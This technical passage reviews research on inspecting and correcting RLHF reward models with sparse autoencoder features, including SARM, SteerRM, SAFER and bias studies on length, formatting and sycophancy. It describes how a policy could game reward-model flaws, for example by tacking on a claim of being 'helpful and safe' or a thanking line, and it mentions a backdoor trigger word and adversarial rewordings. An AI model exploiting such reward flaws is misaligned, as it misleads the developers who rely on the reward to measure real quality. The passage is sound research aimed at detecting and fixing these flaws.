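Developers who train a language model on human feedback first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. They can inspect the reward model before the expensive run begins. In that run, the language model, or policy, trains on scores from the same reward model.

Inspecting the reward model avoids the pilot proposal's assumption that a full run will adopt the same proxy as a small one. If the reward model gives extra points for bold text, a policy of any size will earn them by using bold text. The designer instead has to assume that the policy will discover the flaw and that exploiting it will increase the policy's total reward.

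The main studies of reward-model features show what inspection can find in a reward model and how far a designer can correct it. None of them went on to train a policy, so they don't show whether a feature they found is the one a policy would exploit.

### What preference training leaves open

Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. For each pair in the data, people preferred *y*₁ to *y*₂. Training minimizes the average of

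loss = −log *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where *σ*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

The value of *σ* is the probability that the reward model assigns to the human choice. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, this probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a property that both answers share has no effect on it. The model can learn to give higher scores for a property that usually belongs to the preferred answer, whether or not people cared about that property. If preferred answers tend to be both more accurate and longer, the model can predict many of the choices from length alone.

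### Splitting a score among features

A typical reward model is a language model whose final activations *h* feed into a linear head, so that *r* = *w* · *h*, ignoring a constant. Writing *h* as a sum of sparse features, in the notation used earlier for SHIFT, gives

*r* = *f*₁(*w* · *v*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*w* · *v*ₙ) + *w* · *b* + *w* · *ε*

Each feature contributes its strength times a fixed number, so the designer doesn't need to average over a path, as the CoinRun attributions required. The last term comes from the autoencoder's error and is the part of the score that the dictionary doesn't account for. The split is exact only at the final layer, because features from earlier layers pass through further layers that can combine them nonlinearly.

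Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM that has no unexplained term. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from halfway through a Llama 3 model and discarded the later layers. They then trained a head that computes the score directly from the feature strengths *z*ᵢ:

*r* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

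The researchers used the ordinary loss and about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o then labeled each feature based on passages that activated it. One feature, which the researchers titled "calculations and programming", has a weight of +0.000801, and another, "ethical considerations", has a weight of +0.000706.

The second title may describe its feature too favorably, since one of the three passages printed for that feature is a stock closing line inviting the user to ask further questions. The example below uses the two real weights with invented strengths. Answer A has the better calculation, and answer B ends with the closing line. Points are in ten-thousandths.

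| Feature | Weight | A: strength | A: points | B: strength | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 | 100 | 801.0 | 60 | 480.6 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 423.6 |
| Total | | | 801.0 | | 904.2 |

Answer B wins because of its last sentence. Setting the second weight to zero would reverse the result, but it would also remove the points for answers that handle an ethical question well.

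Zhang and colleagues changed a weight in this way for a feature related to safety. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly moved for other answers. Under the formula, an answer's score cannot change if the feature is inactive, so these results are evidence that the feature is active mainly on the intended answers.

The readable design did not make the reward model less accurate. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model with 7.5 billion parameters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. They did not train a policy on the reward model's scores.

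### What inspection has turned up

An early study applied sparse autoencoders to a reward model with 7 billion parameters, finding about 32,000 features in each of six layers. The researcher selected the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences from a public set of about 155,000 pairs. The researcher then estimated how much each feature affected the scores, ablated the 300 most influential features one at a time, and wrote short answers to test what the features seemed to reward or penalize.

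Several of the features were undesirable. The reward model penalized web addresses, so an answer with an invented address scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. It rewarded conceding that the user was right. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the answer's score.

Ablating the features reduced these effects but often didn't eliminate them. Removing the five strongest features for web addresses still left a gap. No tests based on the features for film titles and famous names succeeded.

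A reader asked whether the researcher had needed the features, since one could read high-scoring answers, notice that many are long or contain thanks, and then edit an answer to check whether these traits affect the score. The reader believed that laboratories already worked this way.

The researcher replied that features can show when an edit has changed more than intended. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test for length might also delete its final punctuation, which affected this model's scores. Detecting such "fat-hand" interventions, which Atrey and colleagues described, is an advantage. But the study did not compare the two approaches, so the reader's question remains open.

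Others suggested that the reward model might apply crude rules only to unusual text. The researcher thought the assistant in the training data had probably never thanked the user and acknowledged the thanks in the same reply. This defense is weaker for a reward model than for a model that only judges ordinary answers, because a policy in training can start producing kinds of text that are absent from the preference data.

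Later work gives the simpler approach some support. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and, from the models' scores alone, found two biases that they considered new. They found the first by moving the correct answer around in a list of options. Results differed by between 2% and 28% depending on its position.

The other new bias concerns writing style. The researchers measured how probable each of ten language models made an answer compared with the median of the other nine, and correlated this difference with the reward over 4,800 answers. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some of the language models. A policy might therefore gain reward by imitating another model's style.

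Feature labels can also hide a proxy. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that respond to Markdown, the symbols that mark headings, lists and bold text. One feature that responded to headings and code blocks had an automatically generated label about installing software. Another responded to the symbols for bold and italics, but its label was about data structures and functions in programming. Someone who read only the labels would probably have missed that these features respond to formatting.

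Sun and colleagues found these features by comparing 500 answers with copies that had the same words but no formatting. This is an efficient way to find the features behind a bias, but researchers have to suspect the bias first.

### Removing a bias from the score

Sun and colleagues then took the ten formatting features that responded most strongly and consistently, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. They did this for six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, using public dictionaries for the base model. The table shows average accuracy over the six models on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers.

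| Items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (the right answer has better formatting) | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal (both have the same formatting) | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard (the wrong answer has better formatting) | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The gain of 7.3 points on hard items is progress. The loss on easy items is not a concern, because formatting helps the model on those items and a model that ignored formatting would lose that help. Such a model should do about equally well on easy and hard items. The method reduced the gap between them from 41.9 points to 29.5, or by about 30%. Some of the remaining gap may come from other aspects of style.

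The method also discards whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. Sun and colleagues chose the first ten layers because the dictionaries worked well there, but even in those layers, passing activations through a dictionary changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, depending on the layer. Some of the changes in accuracy may therefore have nothing to do with formatting.

The same ten features did not suit every reward model, because the models shared them but used them differently. When Sun and colleagues applied the features they had found in a Skywork model to the Tulu model, Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard items but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy ones. Tulu now did better when the right answer had the plainer formatting, so the repair had apparently reversed its formatting preference.

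Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers directly from the activations. This reduced accuracy to near chance, and they concluded that effective repair requires sparse features. That conclusion is too broad, because they subtracted the same amount from every answer, including plain ones, and Fein and colleagues had more success with a gentler method that also used no sparse autoencoder.

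That method starts with two sets of answers that differ in one respect, such as length. If *p* is the difference between their average activations, scaled to length 1, the corrected activation is

*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*p* · *h*)*p*

With a linear head, this changes the score by −*α*(*p* · *h*)(*w* · *p*). The correction is large only if the answer has a lot of the property and the reward model rewards or penalizes it.

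To test for length bias, the researchers had a language model expand correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The oldest reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it often scored the right answer higher once it was longer. Several newer models penalized length enough to score wrong answers above long correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the old preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

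Removing the length direction narrowed the gap in both cases and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced a bias against answers that began with an expression of uncertainty, which had cut accuracy by 22.6% on average.

But a full correction could do harm. The researchers measured the correlation between the confidence level each reward model preferred in an answer and whether the model had picked the right answer. Removing the directions for stated confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, probably because the second model had been using stated confidence sensibly.

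The method did not work for sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user. The researchers selected questions that each reward model answered correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then scored the wrong answer higher between 24% and 63% of the time. Subtracting a direction for agreement reduced this rate, but always either made the models less likely to favor agreement with correct suggestions or caused other problems.

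The formula may explain why. If agreement adds the same amount to the score whether the user is right or wrong, removing it lowers the score by the same amount in both cases. Agreement, like the keys in the keys-and-chests game, is a legitimate feature that gets the wrong weight in particular situations.

### Changing the preference data

A designer can also use a feature to correct the data and then train a new reward model, which is the closest equivalent to changing a game's level generator after inspecting a pilot. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this with reward models of about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on roughly 102,000 pairs mainly about safety.

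The researchers looked for sparse features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o rated how closely the top features related to safety, and they kept 32 with the highest rating. For each answer, they added up the activity of the features linked to safe behavior, subtracted that of the features linked to unsafe behavior, and divided by the answer's length. Each pair's safety score was the preferred answer's result minus the rejected answer's.

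To test the scores, they reversed the human choice in the 5% of pairs that most strongly favored safety and retrained. In another experiment, they dropped the pairs with the lowest scores. The table gives accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, an earlier version of the same test.

| Change to the data | 1B: safety | 1B: chat | 3B: safety | 3B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 89.39 | 94.86 | 89.11 |
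| Reverse 5%, random | 92.84 | 84.08 | 93.92 | 84.64 |
| Reverse 5%, by reward difference | 77.70 | 57.54 | 81.08 | 54.47 |
| Reverse 5%, by safety features | 71.76 | 91.34 | 75.14 | 90.50 |
| Drop 4%, random | 92.97 | 91.06 | 94.32 | 92.74 |
| Drop 4%, by safety features | 94.20 | 90.77 | 96.46 | 90.86 |

The reversals are strong evidence that the features identify the pairs from which the models learn safety. Reversing those pairs reduced safety more than the alternatives did and left chat performance intact. The improvement from dropping pairs is much less certain. It was under two points for each model, dropping 4% of pairs was the best of five shares tried, and dropping pairs at random sometimes changed the safety score by about a point.

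Dropping low-scoring pairs could remove correct preferences as well as harmful ones. In one low-scoring pair, people had preferred advice on using someone else's personal information without getting caught, so dropping it makes sense. In another, the user asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and people had correctly preferred writing advice to a refusal, but the pair still received a negative safety score. If a designer dropped many pairs like this one, the next reward model might learn to favor refusals whenever a request contains an alarming word.

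Shi and colleagues retrained reward models but no policy. Their method also started from a chosen topic, so it tests whether features can guide a correction but not whether they can reveal a proxy that no one suspected.

### Searching for answers the reward model misjudges

Policy optimization samples many answers and reinforces those with high scores, which can include answers the reward model scored highly by mistake. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a more direct search for such errors. For each of four reward models, the researchers took pairs of answers that the model had ranked correctly and altered them in ways meant to preserve their meaning until the model preferred the worse answer.

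They used three kinds of alteration:

- GPT-4o reworded the parts of both answers that most affected the score.
- The better answer got a warning that it might be harmful, and the worse one got a sentence calling it helpful and safe.
- The prompt got a trigger word, for a reward model that other researchers had deliberately corrupted to respond to it.

The researchers then trained a classifier to recognize the altered pairs. On reworded safety conversations, it was 92% to 95% accurate with sparse features, but only 51% to 56% accurate with the model's ordinary activations. However, a classifier trained to tell successful rewrites from untouched originals may partly learn to recognize GPT-4o's wording. Rewrites that left the reward model's choice unchanged would be a useful control.

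Correcting the errors was harder than detecting them. The researchers trained a small correction that adjusts each score based on the answer's sparse features. On the safety conversations, it restored the right choice in 81% to 100% of the pairs with added sentences, but in only 21% to 65% of the reworded pairs. A few features can capture the distinct effect of an added sentence, whereas rewording makes small changes throughout the answer.

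The added sentences are a debatable test, because a warning that an answer may be misleading gives a reader some reason to distrust it. Still, they suggest that a policy could easily exploit the reward model by learning to end every answer with a statement that it is helpful and safe. The researchers propose monitoring the unstable features during policy training, but leave this to future work. They cite a 2023 study by Shen and colleagues, which found that inconsistent reward models lead to worse policies. That finding links flaws in the reward to the policy's quality, but does not show that a policy exploits the particular features an inspection finds.

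### Why a clean inspection can fail

An inspector examines a reward model on answers that already exist, but training changes which answers the policy gives. Developers commonly limit this change by subtracting a penalty, *β* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the original model. If *π*₀(*y*) is the original probability of answer *y* to a given prompt, the best policy under this objective is

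*π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains a quirk that earns 5 extra points, and that all other answers score the same. With *β* = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the quirk by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability from 0.01% to 69%. A designer who had read 1,000 answers from the original model would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing the quirk even once.

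Fein and colleagues came closest to testing a reward model under this kind of pressure. They generated 64 answers to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the best, with and without the length correction. On a set of open-ended prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%.

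Picking the best of 64 answers is much weaker optimization than the policy training in the example. The quirk would appear among the 64 answers only 0.6% of the time, so this test would almost never reveal it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine how far policies learn the measured biases.

Inspecting features could in principle work better than reading answers, because SARM's weights are visible even for inactive features. A large weight on an unfamiliar feature would be a warning. But a feature's label comes from passages that activate it, so a feature that never activates in the inspector's sample has a weight but no label.

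The weight may also be arbitrary. In SARM, the slope of the score with respect to *w*ᵢ is *z*ᵢ, which is zero whenever the feature is inactive. If a feature is inactive in every preference pair, the preference loss never adjusts its weight, which stays near its initial value. A policy that produces text unlike the preference data could then gain or lose reward through weights that were never fitted to human choices.

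Inspecting the reward model again during policy training would help. The designer could sample answers from the current policy every few hundred steps and see which features contribute much more to the score than they did at the start. These features would give the designer a short list to check, though a rising feature is not necessarily a flaw, since correct calculations should also become more common. If one turned out to be a stock closing line, the designer could stop the run and collect preference pairs in which only some of the answers end that way.

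### Reconstructing the reward from the policy

After training, a designer can work backwards from the policy to the reward that would explain it. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

*r*(*y*) = *β* log(*π*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*)) + a constant for each prompt

In the example, the quirk's probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.688, while the combined probability of all other answers fell from 0.9999 to 0.312. The two log ratios differ by 10, and multiplying this difference by *β* = 0.5 recovers the 5 extra points.

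The designer could then check which of the reward model's features best explain the reconstructed reward. If the reward model gives many points for thanking the user but the reconstructed reward does not, the policy never exploited that flaw. Perhaps it rarely tried such answers, or other answers scored higher. This comparison would answer the question that the inspection studies do not.

The reverse mismatch, where the reconstructed reward favors something that the reward model does not, would be just as informative. The policy may have learned a proxy of its own, as the CoinRun agent did under a correct reward. The formula assumes that the policy has reached the optimum, so the mismatch could also mean that training stopped too early. The reconstruction cannot separate two features that always occur together in the answers that the designer examines.

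The designer gets this evidence only after training a policy. Training a small policy on the same reward model would provide it sooner, but would again leave open whether a larger policy exploits the same flaws.
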